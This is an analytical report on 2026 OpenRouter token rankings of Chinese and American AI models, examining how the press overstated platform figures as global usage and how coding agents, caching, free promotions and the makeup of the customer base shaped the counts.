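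Terry Zhang, a developer in Hong Kong, told the Financial Times that he spent about $50 a day using Kimi for roughly 80 per cent of his work and used Claude for more complex tasks. Doing everything with Claude would have cost him about $900 a day. If that $900 is spread evenly over his work, the fifth he gave to Claude cost about $180, so the $50 must cover Kimi alone. On that assumption, nearly four-fifths of his spending went to Claude, although a ranking by tokens would count him as mainly a Kimi user.

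(In a Korean summary of the article, DigitalToday reported that Zhang had cut his daily spending to $50. That leaves out whatever he still paid Anthropic.)

Chinese outlets acknowledged limits to what the figures show. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported in September that Chinese models led "despite lacking in intelligent capabilities", a blunter judgement than most American newspapers made. In November the outlet wrote that foreign models remained highly competitive where customers pay for high-value tasks, and that Chinese companies had trouble turning traffic into income. Zhong Xinlong, who directs AI research at a Chinese industry research centre, told China Daily that usage is not the same as technological leadership or commercial success.

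Minevich belongs in this group as well as among the enthusiasts. He thought America was winning on capability but losing on distribution, and he cited an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending.

The Chinese analyst Liao argued in *China AI System #4* that American cloud companies earn much of the money from Chinese models used abroad, because foreign customers often use open-weight models hosted by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Weijin, another Chinese analyst, reached a similar conclusion using the example of DeepSeek V3.2, which American providers such as DeepInfra also offered on OpenRouter. Weijin noted that MiMo-V2-Pro was an exception. Only Xiaomi provided it in mid-April, so Xiaomi received the revenue, even though some of its computers were in Singapore and the Netherlands.

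Yicai Global and Axios both described a split but disagreed about who should worry. Yicai Global thought the problem was China's, since Chinese companies had the traffic without the income. Axios was more concerned about the American companies, because the stock market values of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on customers continuing to need expensive models. Both could be right for a time. In the longer run, the American companies can afford to lose the cheap tasks if the expensive ones keep growing, but they will lose their main source of income if cheap models become good enough for those too.

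The division also doesn't follow national borders very closely. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks and was expensive by Chinese standards. Soon afterwards, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, which brought the model into the top ten.

### How a platform total became global usage

OpenRouter says its ranking counts tokens processed through its own API. Other publications made broader claims as they repeated the figures. National Business Daily added up the tokens for the "listed" Chinese models, but many outlets dropped that word and presented the sum as the total for all Chinese models. This was the least noticeable change and perhaps the most important one for February, when the two countries may have been about level once unlisted models are included.

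Some reports also presented OpenRouter's figures as global totals. CGTN published the February totals under a headline about "global token usage", although every figure in the article came from OpenRouter. On 23 March, Wallstreetcn's *The usage of domestic models has surpassed that of American models* (2026) called the list a "global model invocation ranking", while explaining that the totals came from the top nine models. Lv reported the same nine models under a headline about "global usage".

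Some headlines then presented the use of Chinese models as the use of AI in China. On 26 February, GMT8 Press' *China's AI usage surpasses the United States for the first time* (2026) reported the same 4.12 and 2.94 trillion tokens. Two days later, Deep News' *China's AI Token Usage Surpasses US for the First Time* reported them to investors. Many readers would take "China's AI usage" to mean how much people in China use AI, but the figures measured how much OpenRouter's customers, most of them outside China, used models from Chinese companies.

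This confusion became easier in April, because a figure for use inside China was also in the news. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, had announced in March that the country processed 140 trillion tokens a day. Yang, in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the business school CEIBS in Shanghai, began with the OpenRouter ranking and mentioned the 140 trillion two paragraphs later. Gordon put the two facts in neighbouring sentences, though he correctly specified that the Chinese models had passed the American ones "on OpenRouter". The two figures are almost unrelated, because the 140 trillion covers use in China, mostly outside OpenRouter, while most use on OpenRouter is outside China.

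Chu presented OpenRouter's total for the week of 5 to 11 October as a global figure, writing that "AI models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens". At the official rate announced in March, China alone would have processed that many in about thirty hours.

The table compares some of the headlines with the figures beneath them.

| Outlet or author (2026) | Claim in the headline | What the figures covered |
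|---|---|---|
| Gülen, 25 February | 61% market share on OpenRouter | Chinese share of the top ten models' tokens |
| GMT8 Press, 26 February | China's AI usage passes that of the US | Chinese and US models on OpenRouter |
| CGTN, late February | Chinese models lead in global token usage | Leading models on OpenRouter |
| Lv, 23 March | Chinese models lead by global usage | Top nine models on OpenRouter |
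| Yang, 16 April | China overtook the US in token usage | Weekly OpenRouter data |
| eWeek, 24 July | 60% of US business tokens on OpenRouter | US companies' tokens on OpenRouter |
| China Daily, 28 September | Chinese models lead weekly global AI usage | Chinese and US models on OpenRouter |
| Yicai Global, 23 November | Chinese models rank first on OpenRouter | Top nine models on OpenRouter |

The global wording was more common in Chinese headlines, with exceptions on both sides. Yicai was naming OpenRouter in its headlines by September. Korea's Asia Business Daily, in a report based on a Hong Kong newspaper, used the headline *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US* and named OpenRouter only in the text.

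The exaggeration also began before the crossover. In December 2025, the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News published *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, which presented a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz as a finding about "total global use of the technology". The study's figure covered only usage on OpenRouter, and only in the weeks when the Chinese models' share was highest. OpenRouter's own announcement, which referred to "global LLM traffic", probably contributed to the mistake.

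The word "global" may be part of the problem. OpenRouter is global in the sense that people in many countries use it, but writers can easily apply the word to its token total too. 华侨网 introduced OpenRouter as a global platform and then gave its 69 trillion tokens as the total for AI models worldwide, in an article that also warned against hasty conclusions. Liao separated the platform's customers by country more carefully than most, but even he at one point described a share of OpenRouter's tokens as a share of "global tokens".

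Outlets also dropped warnings when summarising one another. DigitalToday repeated the Financial Times' price comparison and its developer's story but left out the statement that OpenRouter accounts for only a fraction of global use. It kept the claim that use of MiniMax M2.5 had risen 476 per cent in the month to 20 March. But M2.5's weekly total fell 29 per cent between the week of 16 to 22 February and the week of 9 to 15 March. The 476 per cent figure probably compares a full month with the month before it, when the model had existed for only about a week.

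Chinese and Western outlets differed more in what they covered than in what they concluded. Chinese outlets reported the weekly totals and how long the lead had lasted, which was 15 weeks in August, 22 in late September and 30 in November. These counts imply that the run began in the last week of April, so it doesn't include the February crossover. American articles in July focused more on which American companies had switched and how this would affect OpenAI and Anthropic.

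### The holiday-promotion claim

On 4 March, the Shanghai column in City News Service advised "cautious optimism" about the figures, saying that much of the initial surge was "driven by the Chinese domestic market". This explanation would undermine the idea that foreign developers produced the lead. During the Lunar New Year period, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had promoted their AI apps with free trials and gifts worth millions.

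The holiday promotions cannot explain much of the rise on OpenRouter, which does not count conversations in companies' own apps. The Chinese models that led the ranking in February came from MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, and the column did not name any of these companies as running a holiday campaign. The crossover week also came before the nine-day holiday, according to the column's dates, although some promotions may have started early.

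Customers in China also appear to use too few tokens to explain the surge. Liao pointed out that customers with Chinese billing addresses had 6.01 per cent of the tokens in the OpenRouter study, and concluded that the surge looked unlike a "domestic craze". A rough calculation supports him. Between the weeks of 2 to 8 and 16 to 22 February, the listed Chinese models gained 2.89 trillion tokens. At 6 per cent of the platform's total, customers in China would have used between 0.7 and 0.8 trillion tokens in the later week. Even if they had used only Chinese models that week and none in the earlier one, they would account for less than 30 per cent of the gain.

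The 6 per cent figure covers a period that ended in November 2025, and the share could have grown by February. But even on those extreme assumptions, customers in China would have needed 10 to 12 per cent of the platform's tokens to produce half of the gain. Some Chinese companies may also pay through Singapore, which accounted for another 9 per cent of tokens. Counting every Singapore token as Chinese would raise the maximum Chinese contribution to about 70 per cent of the gain, but nobody has offered evidence that Singapore's customers were mostly Chinese or that they all changed models that fortnight.

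The column also contains evidence against its own explanation. Gülen quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, who attributed the Chinese share to automated programs in the United States, saying that Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms".

Free offers through coding tools did affect the ranking. Kilo Code offered M2.5 free for a week from 12 February, and its competitor Cline ran a similar offer. Both were open to programmers outside China. Weijin was referring to such offers when he called the sudden rises of MiniMax and later Qwen "price-subsidy-driven market expansion". His explanation fits the data much better than the holiday one because OpenRouter's customers actually used these products. The holiday campaigns probably did increase use inside China, where ByteDance's Doubao app had 100 million daily users over the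 New Year, according to Gordon.

### Facts on which the readings depend

These disagreements come down to a few questions about what happened on OpenRouter and how it compares with the rest of the market:

- Who used the Chinese models? National Business Daily's argument needs a large number of customers outside China who were free to choose something else. It would be much weaker if a few companies produced most of the tokens.
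- What were the tokens for? An automated coding program may use millions of tokens on a task that a person would count as one request. A rise in tokens could then come from a change in how people work, with few new users.
- How much of the use was free, and did customers stay when the offers ended? Weijin's explanation predicts that they would leave or move to the next free model.
- How did spending divide? A market split between cheap and expensive work should show American models with a much larger share of the money than of the tokens.
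- Do other measures of AI use show the same movement? If companies with contracts and direct accounts later turned to Chinese models as well, OpenRouter was an early indicator. If they did not, its customers were unusual.

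## Who OpenRouter's users are and where they work

National Business Daily was right that most demand for Chinese models on OpenRouter came from outside China. Nearly half of the platform's traffic came from the United States, and American companies used Chinese models far more from February onwards. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, and they probably include a much larger share of small companies and people who like to try new models than AI users generally do.

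### Tokens by country

In the web version of *State of AI*, Aubakirova and colleagues list the ten countries with the most OpenRouter traffic. The United States accounts for 47.17 per cent of tokens and China for 6.01 per cent. In February, press reports presented these figures as shares of users. Asia Business Daily, for example, wrote that nearly half of the users were American. The figures do not directly measure the number of users or how much they spent.

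| Country of billing address | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 47.17 |
| Singapore | 9.21 |
| Germany | 7.51 |
| China | 6.01 |
| South Korea | 2.88 |
| Netherlands | 2.65 |
| United Kingdom | 2.52 |
| Canada | 1.90 |
| Japan | 1.77 |
| India | 1.62 |
| More than 60 others | 16.76 |

A single customer can noticeably change such figures. In May 2025, the share of tokens from requests that used outside tools jumped, and Aubakirova and colleagues attributed most of the jump to "one sizable account".

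The table has no dates. If the shares cover all thirteen months of the study's main data, the last few months count most because traffic was growing fast.

The shares are also less precise than their two decimal places imply. North America has 47.22 per cent of tokens in the table by continent, but the United States and Canada alone add up to 49.07 per cent in the country table. The two tables must cover different dates or sort some accounts differently. The gap is less than two percentage points, so it hardly affects the comparison between America and China.

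In the country table, 52.83 per cent of tokens came from outside the United States, which agrees with the paper version's statement that over half of usage did. Chinese press reports about "overseas developers" refer instead to developers outside China, including Americans, who are the largest group and account for half of all tokens from outside China.

The study reports spending only as weekly shares by continent. Asia's share rose from about 13 per cent in the earliest weeks to about 31 per cent in the latest. North America had less than half for most of the period, and Europe usually had between 15 and a little over 20 per cent. China's share may therefore have grown by February, but the rise in Asian spending may not have come mainly from China, since Singapore, South Korea, Japan and India together accounted for two and a half times as many tokens.

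### The limits of billing addresses

Aubakirova and colleagues used billing addresses because the location data attached to requests is usually imprecise or anonymised. Even precise data would place a program running on a rented server wherever the server is. A payment method links an account to a country, though not necessarily the one where its users work. The authors acknowledge that some customers pay through third parties or share an organisation's account.

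These errors can go in either direction. If an American company's engineers in Bangalore use the head office's account, their tokens count as American. If a Chinese company pays through a subsidiary in Singapore, its tokens count as Singaporean. Resellers and apps are even harder to place, because they pay OpenRouter themselves and serve their own customers. If a role-playing app registered in Delaware had most of its players in Brazil, all their tokens would still count as American.

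Singapore has about six million people but accounts for 9.21 per cent of tokens, roughly eleven times as many per resident as the United States. Local demand is unlikely to explain the difference. Companies from China, the rest of Asia and the West run regional businesses from Singapore, and the study does not break down Singapore's tokens by customer nationality.

Even so, only a limited amount of Chinese use could have been counted as Singapore's. China and Singapore together had 15.2 per cent of tokens. Hong Kong is not among the top ten, so if the study counted it separately, it had no more than India's 1.62 per cent, which would bring the total for all three to at most about 17 per cent. Some Chinese customers may have paid through addresses in other countries, but there would have to be very many of them to overturn the finding that most of OpenRouter's traffic came from outside China.

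Some of the Singapore traffic may come from customers in China using American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in mainland China, so an intermediary abroad is much more useful for reaching GPT or Claude than for reaching DeepSeek's models, which a developer in Shanghai can buy directly from DeepSeek without OpenRouter's fee. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

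The language of prompts is only a rough guide to where users are. Aubakirova and colleagues found that 82.87 per cent of tokens were in English and 4.95 per cent in simplified Chinese, followed by Russian (2.47), Spanish (1.43) and Thai (1.03). But the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and all of Oceania together accounted for only about 53 per cent of tokens, so English tokens amounting to roughly 30 per cent of the total must have come from accounts elsewhere. Programmers in many countries write their instructions in English, and Chinese programmers can do the same.

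Singapore's accounts probably don't belong mostly to Chinese companies that write to the models in Chinese, because simplified Chinese should then have a share much larger than 5 per cent. The accounts could still belong to Chinese companies that send code and English instructions.

### American companies and Chinese models

The most direct evidence of American demand is the OpenRouter figures that CNBC published on 7 July. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models accounted for 4.5 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter. Their share averaged 11 per cent over the twelve months before 8 February 2026. From that date it was above 30 per cent every week and peaked at 46 per cent. Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies* reproduces the opening of CNBC's report, and Quartz (2026) and ifeng's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026) give the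 same figures.

Chinese models took the lead in the ranking in the week beginning 9 February, while American companies were moving to them.

The 58 per cent that Minevich quoted for mid-July matches a figure that the market commentator The Kobeissi Letter posted on X and Benzinga's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals* reported. According to the post, the share had nearly tripled since mid-January, so it must have been about 20 per cent then.

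The next table compares American companies with all OpenRouter users. The right-hand column uses Codesota's shares for spring 2025 and spring 2026, the *State of AI* average, and the two-thirds figure Jiemian reported in late July. The dates match only roughly.

| Period | Chinese share, US companies | Chinese share, all customers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | 15% (spring) |
| Twelve months before 8 February 2026 | 11% | 13% (to November 2025, open-weight models only) |
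| 8 February to early July 2026 | 30 to 46% | 52% (four weeks to 14 April) |
| Mid-July 2026 | 58% | about 67% (late July) |

American companies used Chinese models less than OpenRouter's customers as a whole did, but they were catching up. In early 2025, Chinese models' share of American companies' usage was less than a third of their share across the platform. By July, it was nearly nine-tenths of the platform-wide share. This is slightly at odds with a comment by OpenRouter's Chris Clark, whom Gülen quoted in February, that Chinese open-weight models were especially common in automated work at American firms. Clark could still be right if the same firms used American models for most other work.

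Chinese models also seem to have passed American ones among these companies only in March, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Benzinga describes their lead in July as the first, but July may only have been when they had a clear majority. They could have led in March with 46 per cent or less if models from third countries had some of the rest. A crossover in March would fit the estimate from the unlisted models, which puts the point when Chinese models overtook American ones across the platform several weeks later than reported in the headlines.

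The July figures are harder to reconcile. The Kobeissi Letter's series briefly reached 63 per cent in the first week of July, when CNBC was reporting a high of 46 per cent. CNBC's data may have ended in June, but the share would then have had to rise by at least 17 percentage points in about a week. The two series may instead define American companies differently.

Benzinga and ifeng both report the figures but don't explain how OpenRouter identifies an American company. OpenRouter probably starts from the billing address, as the *State of AI* study did, and then needs some way to tell businesses from individuals. A founder who pays with a personal card might not count as a company, and the American subsidiary of a Chinese company might count as American.

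#### A rough estimate for February

The company figures allow a rough estimate of how much Americans used Chinese models in the week of 16 to 22 February. OpenRouter processed between 12.1 and 13.95 trillion tokens that week. If Americans accounted for 47 per cent, as in the study, they used 5.7 to 6.6 trillion. If 30 per cent of those went to Chinese models, the minimum in the company figures, that makes 1.7 to 2 trillion, or at least about a third of the 5.16 trillion tokens processed by the listed Chinese models.

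American demand for Chinese models was therefore probably more than twice as large as demand from China, which came to at most about 0.8 trillion tokens. The 47 per cent includes American individuals, whose choices the company figures don't cover. But even if companies accounted for only half of American tokens and individuals used no Chinese models, American companies would still have used 0.9 to 1 trillion Chinese-model tokens, slightly more than everyone in China. The estimate also leaves roughly 2.5 trillion for customers in other countries, so the surge was not purely American.

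#### Mistakes in the coverage

Some outlets confused US companies' traffic with that of the whole platform. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* presented CNBC's figures of 30 and 46 per cent as shares of all OpenRouter traffic. That cannot be right, because Codesota found that six Chinese developers already had 52 per cent of all traffic in the spring. Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* referred to "enterprise token volume", which suggests large corporations, but CNBC described the users only as US companies.

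Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* has a headline about American firms, but its token figures cover all customers. Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, 78 per cent more than American ones. Nikkei Asia linked the rise to American export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models that month. Whether American companies were the ones that switched cannot be determined from platform totals, though the high July shares would be consistent with that.

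#### Why OpenRouter may exaggerate American demand

A more basic problem is that the 58 per cent covers only the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter, and they have a particular reason to buy Chinese models there. A company that wants Claude can easily go to Anthropic, but if it buys a DeepSeek model from DeepSeek, its data goes to a Chinese company. Many American users avoid this by using hosting services such as OpenRouter, which keep the data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

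A company that uses 100 billion tokens a week might buy 80 billion directly from Anthropic and 20 billion through OpenRouter, including 12 billion from Chinese models. Chinese models would then account for 60 per cent of its OpenRouter tokens but only 12 per cent of its total use. The real proportions are unknown and will differ between companies. The rise from 4.5 to 58 per cent is still good evidence that American companies on OpenRouter changed which models they used, but 58 per cent is probably much too high an estimate for American companies in general.

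### The kind of developer OpenRouter attracts

Nikkei Asia described OpenRouter's users as primarily engineers. Aubakirova and colleagues likewise mention the platform's "developer-centric skew". More than half of the open-weight model use in their sample was role-play, and they write that the use of these models resembles what one might expect from "enthusiasts" or "indie developers". They offer this as an impression and did not survey the customers.

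Individuals may well make up most of the accounts, but they probably don't produce most of the tokens. In February, OpenRouter had 5 million users and processed about 2.4 to 2.8 million tokens per user each week, or roughly 400 requests per user at the average request size in late 2025. Few people would type that many, and a large number of registered users were presumably inactive, so automated programs, many of them inside companies' products, must account for much of the traffic.

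Reporters found many startups using Chinese models, and startups are well placed to switch. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, ifeng reported. But Claude and ChatGPT still dominated in July on LaunchLemonade, which provides AI agents to regulated industries, although the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had reached the top five.

OpenRouter's fee also discourages large buyers, since a company that buys $1 million of credit a year would pay $55,000 in fees at the standard rate. Large companies use OpenRouter, but those that have settled on a single supplier need it less.

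The remaining users tend to change models often. Aubakirova and colleagues describe a user base "eager to experiment" and report that most groups of new users soon left the model they had started with. The most loyal groups they highlight were early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only about 40 per cent of them were still using the same model in the fifth month.

Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla is an example of someone who switches models quickly, though he may not use OpenRouter. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported that he had been using GLM-5.2 for routine tasks such as email and his calendar. He moved many of his daily activities to Kimi K3 within days of its release in July, when GLM-5.2 was only about a month old. Chan and O'Brien expected Chinese models to keep appealing to independent software developers in particular, in America and elsewhere.

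Price-conscious startups, independent developers and frequent switchers are therefore probably over-represented on OpenRouter, and large organisations with settled suppliers under-represented. Most of these differences favour Chinese models. Platforms that serve models from many developers also reach few ordinary businesses. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that, among customers of Ramp, an American expense-management company, only 6.1 per cent of those that spent money on AI in July paid for such a platform.

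## How coding and agent work raises token counts

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, using tools between calls, until it finishes a task. A programmer who hands work to an agent can use as many tokens in a day as thousands of people who each ask a chatbot a few questions. Agents began to use more tokens than people on OpenRouter in February 2026, so the ranking came to depend heavily on which models agents used.

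### Forty calls for one task

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each request must contain everything the model needs to know. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug:

1. The agent's program sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the developer's task and some files.
2. The model replies with a short piece of structured text asking for a tool, for example to open another file or run the tests.
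3. The program runs the tool, which the model cannot do itself because it only produces text.
4. The program adds the model's reply and the tool's result to the history, then sends the whole history back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model gives a final answer.

Say the first request has 10,000 tokens and the agent needs 40 calls. Each call produces 400 tokens of output, and each step adds 1,500 tokens to the history (the 400 from the model and 1,100 from the tool). The second request then has 11,500 tokens and the fortieth has 68,500. For N calls, a starting context C, an addition a and an output o, the total is:

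N × (C + o) + a × N × (N − 1) / 2

With these numbers, the bug fix uses 1,586,000 tokens. If a chat question and its answer take 800 tokens, that is equivalent to about 2,000 questions. A programmer who gives an agent ten such tasks a day uses about as many tokens as 4,000 people who each ask five questions.

The history contains only about 69,000 tokens of different text, so the average token counts 23 times. The last part of the formula grows with the square of the number of calls. A task with 80 calls would use 5.57 million tokens, three and a half times as many as a task with 40. (Many agents shorten their history when it gets long, which slows this growth.)

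Real tasks can be much larger. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex build a game. Codex worked for 52 minutes and used about 33.3 million tokens, of which only 148,000 were output. By the same measure, that equals more than 40,000 chat questions. Willison used a Codex subscription, so none of these tokens went through OpenRouter.

Published figures for how many more tokens agents use than chats vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* gives five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat conversation. But it also gives hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens for an agent's task and thousands for a chat, which implies a ratio of a hundred or more. According to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, a write-up of a talk by OpenRouter's Chris Clark,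 one agent task uses far more tokens than a hundred chats.

### Cached tokens still count

Most of an agent's input is text that the model has already processed. With caching, a provider stores the results of that processing and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 10 per cent of the normal input price for cached text, Google 25 per cent and DeepSeek 2 per cent, according to the newsletter *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026).

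*AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $4.00 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. At those prices, the input for the 40-call bug fix would cost $6.28 without caching and about $0.87 if all repeated text received the cached price.

Caching changes the price of tokens but almost certainly doesn't affect the ranking, because OpenRouter counts all prompt tokens and mentions no exception for cached ones. The totals also suggest that cached tokens are counted. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the platform's October total at 790 trillion tokens, or about 178 trillion a week, which is close to the 172 trillion that the Global Times reported for the week of 5 to 11 October. If OpenRouter's weekly totals left out cached tokens, they would have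 been about a third of that size.

In September, cached input was just under 90 per cent of agents' tokens, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026). Output was around 1 per cent, as in the bug-fix example. When people used models directly, output was about 12 per cent of tokens, and most of the rest was new input.

In January the cached share of agents' tokens was closer to 60 per cent. A repeated token counts as cached only if the provider recognises it and gives the discount, so agents may have been repeating tokens just as much then. Providers have since improved their caching, and almost all of those on OpenRouter had a cache rate above 70 per cent in September.

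### Programming and role-play in 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming rose from about 11 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 per cent late that year. The average request grew from about 1,500 input tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 by late 2025, while average output rose from 150 tokens to 400. Coding requests, which routinely had more than 20,000 input tokens, caused most of this growth, and other requests hardly grew.

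(The paper also puts the average length of a request, input and output together, at a little over 5,400 tokens, which is less than its figure for input alone. The two averages may cover different weeks.)

Programming made up a much smaller share of requests than of tokens. Its prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so its half of the tokens would have come from only a fifth to a quarter of the requests.

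The 11 per cent figure is the less reliable of the two, because it dates from before OpenRouter labelled prompts consistently. The study's 0.25 per cent sample, drawn from billions of requests, was easily large enough, but the classifier processed only the start of each prompt. All forty calls in an agent's task begin with the same standing instructions, so the classifier would repeat any mistake forty times.

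If someone uses a coding tool to draft a grant application, all of that work could count as programming. An assistant whose instructions begin with a description of its personality could count as role-play, even if people use it to fix code.

In the study, programming and technology together made up 39 per cent of Chinese open-weight models' tokens and role-play made up about 33 per cent, so these were not mainly coding models. Use varied by model family. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often accounted for more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, whereas programming accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of Qwen's.

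Most coding on the platform still went to proprietary models, and programming and technology made up over 80 per cent of Anthropic model use. Long coding requests therefore raised token counts for American models well before they did so for Chinese models.

According to Gülen, the February models MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 all specialised in coding and agent work. SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents*, a write-up of another talk by Clark, reports that more than 80 per cent of requests to MiniMax's earlier M2 already ended with the model calling a tool. For Anthropic's models the figure was well over 25 per cent, up from less than 5 per cent about a year earlier.

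Gülen and Yang also wrote that agents produced more than half of OpenRouter's output tokens. Yang attributed this to the OpenRouter and a16z study, but the study found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, handled more than half of all tokens. People also use those models for ordinary questions. In OpenRouter's later count, agents accounted for only 8 per cent of tokens in October 2025.

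No later figures directly continue the programming series. Vouched's *What you need to know about bot and agentic AI traffic* describes a chart from around August 2026 by Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data. The largest category in the chart was "workflow execution", well above code generation. Workflow execution covers many kinds of automated task, including web browsing, and may include work that the older classifier would have labelled as programming.

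### Agents at the time of the crossover

OpenRouter now sorts API keys each month into agentic, human and mixed, based on how often a key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. By this measure, agents first used more tokens than people on 6 February 2026, three days before the crossover week began. OpenRouter has not published the weights it gives to these signals, so outsiders cannot check the classification.

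By 10 August, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, according to the newsletter that listed the cache discounts. The newsletter labels these as weekly figures, but they must be daily averages, because the platform was processing about 69 trillion tokens a week at the time.

Agents' token use had grown 14-fold in six months and people's 2.8-fold, so each group must have used about 0.5 trillion tokens a day in early February. That is roughly 3.6 trillion a week for each group, or between a quarter and a third of OpenRouter's mid-February traffic. Mixed keys must have carried much of the rest. Keys clearly identified as agents' therefore probably did not yet carry most of the traffic at the crossover, although some agent traffic also ran through mixed keys. By October 2026, agentic keys carried 76 per cent of all tokens.

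Much of the later growth came from repeated text. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) reports a16z's finding that more than 85 per cent of the tokens agents used in August were cached. If the cached share was still about 60 per cent in early February, agents' uncached token use grew about fivefold while their total token use grew 14-fold.

### OpenClaw and the coding tools

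OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control a computer, run commands and manage long tasks, became popular in the same weeks. *In just six weeks, OpenClaw has captured an impressive 13%* (GPTProto Official, 2026) describes a chart from a16z and the data company YipitData, in which OpenClaw rose from nothing in late December to 13 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens by mid-February. The post is a weak source because it also describes the chart as showing Claude Code use. If the figure is right, OpenClaw was using at least 1.6 trillion tokens a week, more than the 1.18 trillion by which the listed Chinese models led in the crossover week.

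The evidence is better for March. On 23 March, OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* showed OpenClaw with 4.97 trillion tokens over the past week, up 71 per cent from the week before. OpenRouter's total for 16 to 22 March was 20.4 trillion, so OpenClaw produced nearly a quarter of the platform's traffic. Its weekly tokens grew by about 2.1 trillion, roughly three-fifths of the platform's total growth.

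The table lists daily tokens for OpenClaw and five coding or general agents. The April figures come from Claw Times, a site about OpenClaw. The last two rows compare the six apps with the platform's daily average in the weeks ending 22 March and 5 April.

| App | Around 23 March (billions a day) | Early April (billions a day) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 671 | 822 |
| Kilo Code | 176 | 302 |
| Claude Code | 65.6 | 166 |
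| Cline | 60 | 97.2 |
| Hermes Agent | 12.6 | 64 |
| Roo Code | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| All six | 997 | 1,472 |
| Share of OpenRouter's tokens | about 34% | about 38% |

These shares are minimums for agent traffic, because the ranking includes only apps that opt in. *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* (Willison, 2025) explains that an app gets credit for its tokens by putting its name in the headers of its requests. A company's private agent would not normally appear. The role-play and character-chat apps in the March top twenty, such as Janitor AI and SillyTavern, together used about 80 billion tokens a day, less than 3 per cent of the platform's traffic.

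The app ranking does not show whether users chose a model or kept a tool's default, and nobody has published figures that separate the two. The idea that default settings in OpenClaw or Kilo Code favoured Chinese models therefore remains unproven.

Free offers inside these tools also raised token counts. Aigazine's *GLM-5 Drives Kilo Code to Process 313B Tokens in Single Day* reports that GLM-5 processed 222 billion of the 313 billion tokens, or 71 per cent, while Zhipu was temporarily offering it free. Across all of OpenRouter, GLM-5 processed 780 billion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 February.

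OpenClaw had lost its lead by 26 May, when it used 154 billion tokens and Hermes Agent used 629 billion, according to Captain Jack Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use* (2026). Codesota's *OpenClaw* (2026) reports that it used only 139.8 billion tokens in the thirty days to 24 August, about as many as it had used in five hours in March. Chinese models remained well ahead all summer, so their lead cannot have depended on OpenClaw alone.

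### The origin of Chris Clark's remark

Many articles about the crossover repeat Clark's remark about Chinese open-weight models in agents run by American firms. The wording Gülen quoted seems to come from SaaStr's article on AI agents. It appears there without quotation marks, as the writer's summary of Clark's remark, so the exact words may not be Clark's.

SaaStr's undated article appears to date from around January, before the crossover, because it mentions MiniMax M2 but not M2.5 and says that mainstream reasoning models did not exist 13 months earlier. It also covers a narrower use than the later reports. It describes companies using the best models from major laboratories to plan a task, then sending the tool calls to smaller, cheaper models, "particularly Chinese open-weight models like the Qwen family". The remark was therefore probably not about the large Chinese models that led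 the ranking in February.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. City News Service wrote that agents run by American developers "largely" drove the Chinese share. Yang cited Gülen's article but put a reworded version in quotation marks, and used it to argue that price explained the demand.

The division of labour that SaaStr describes would strongly favour the cheaper model in a token ranking. If Claude planned the 40-call bug fix in the first two calls and a Qwen model made the other 38, Claude would account for only 22,300 tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the total.

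M2's high rate of tool calls supports the part of the remark about agents. The part about America is harder to test because nobody has published agent traffic by country and model. Park reports that Chinese models have had a high share of American companies' tokens since February, which is consistent with the remark, but that share does not separate agents from other uses.

### Agent work as a sign of trust

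Agents' tokens still come from real work. City News Service argued that high token volume is hard to fake because it requires users to carry out complex, multi-step tasks. Yang inferred that the heaviest users were experienced developers who routinely used AI in their work.

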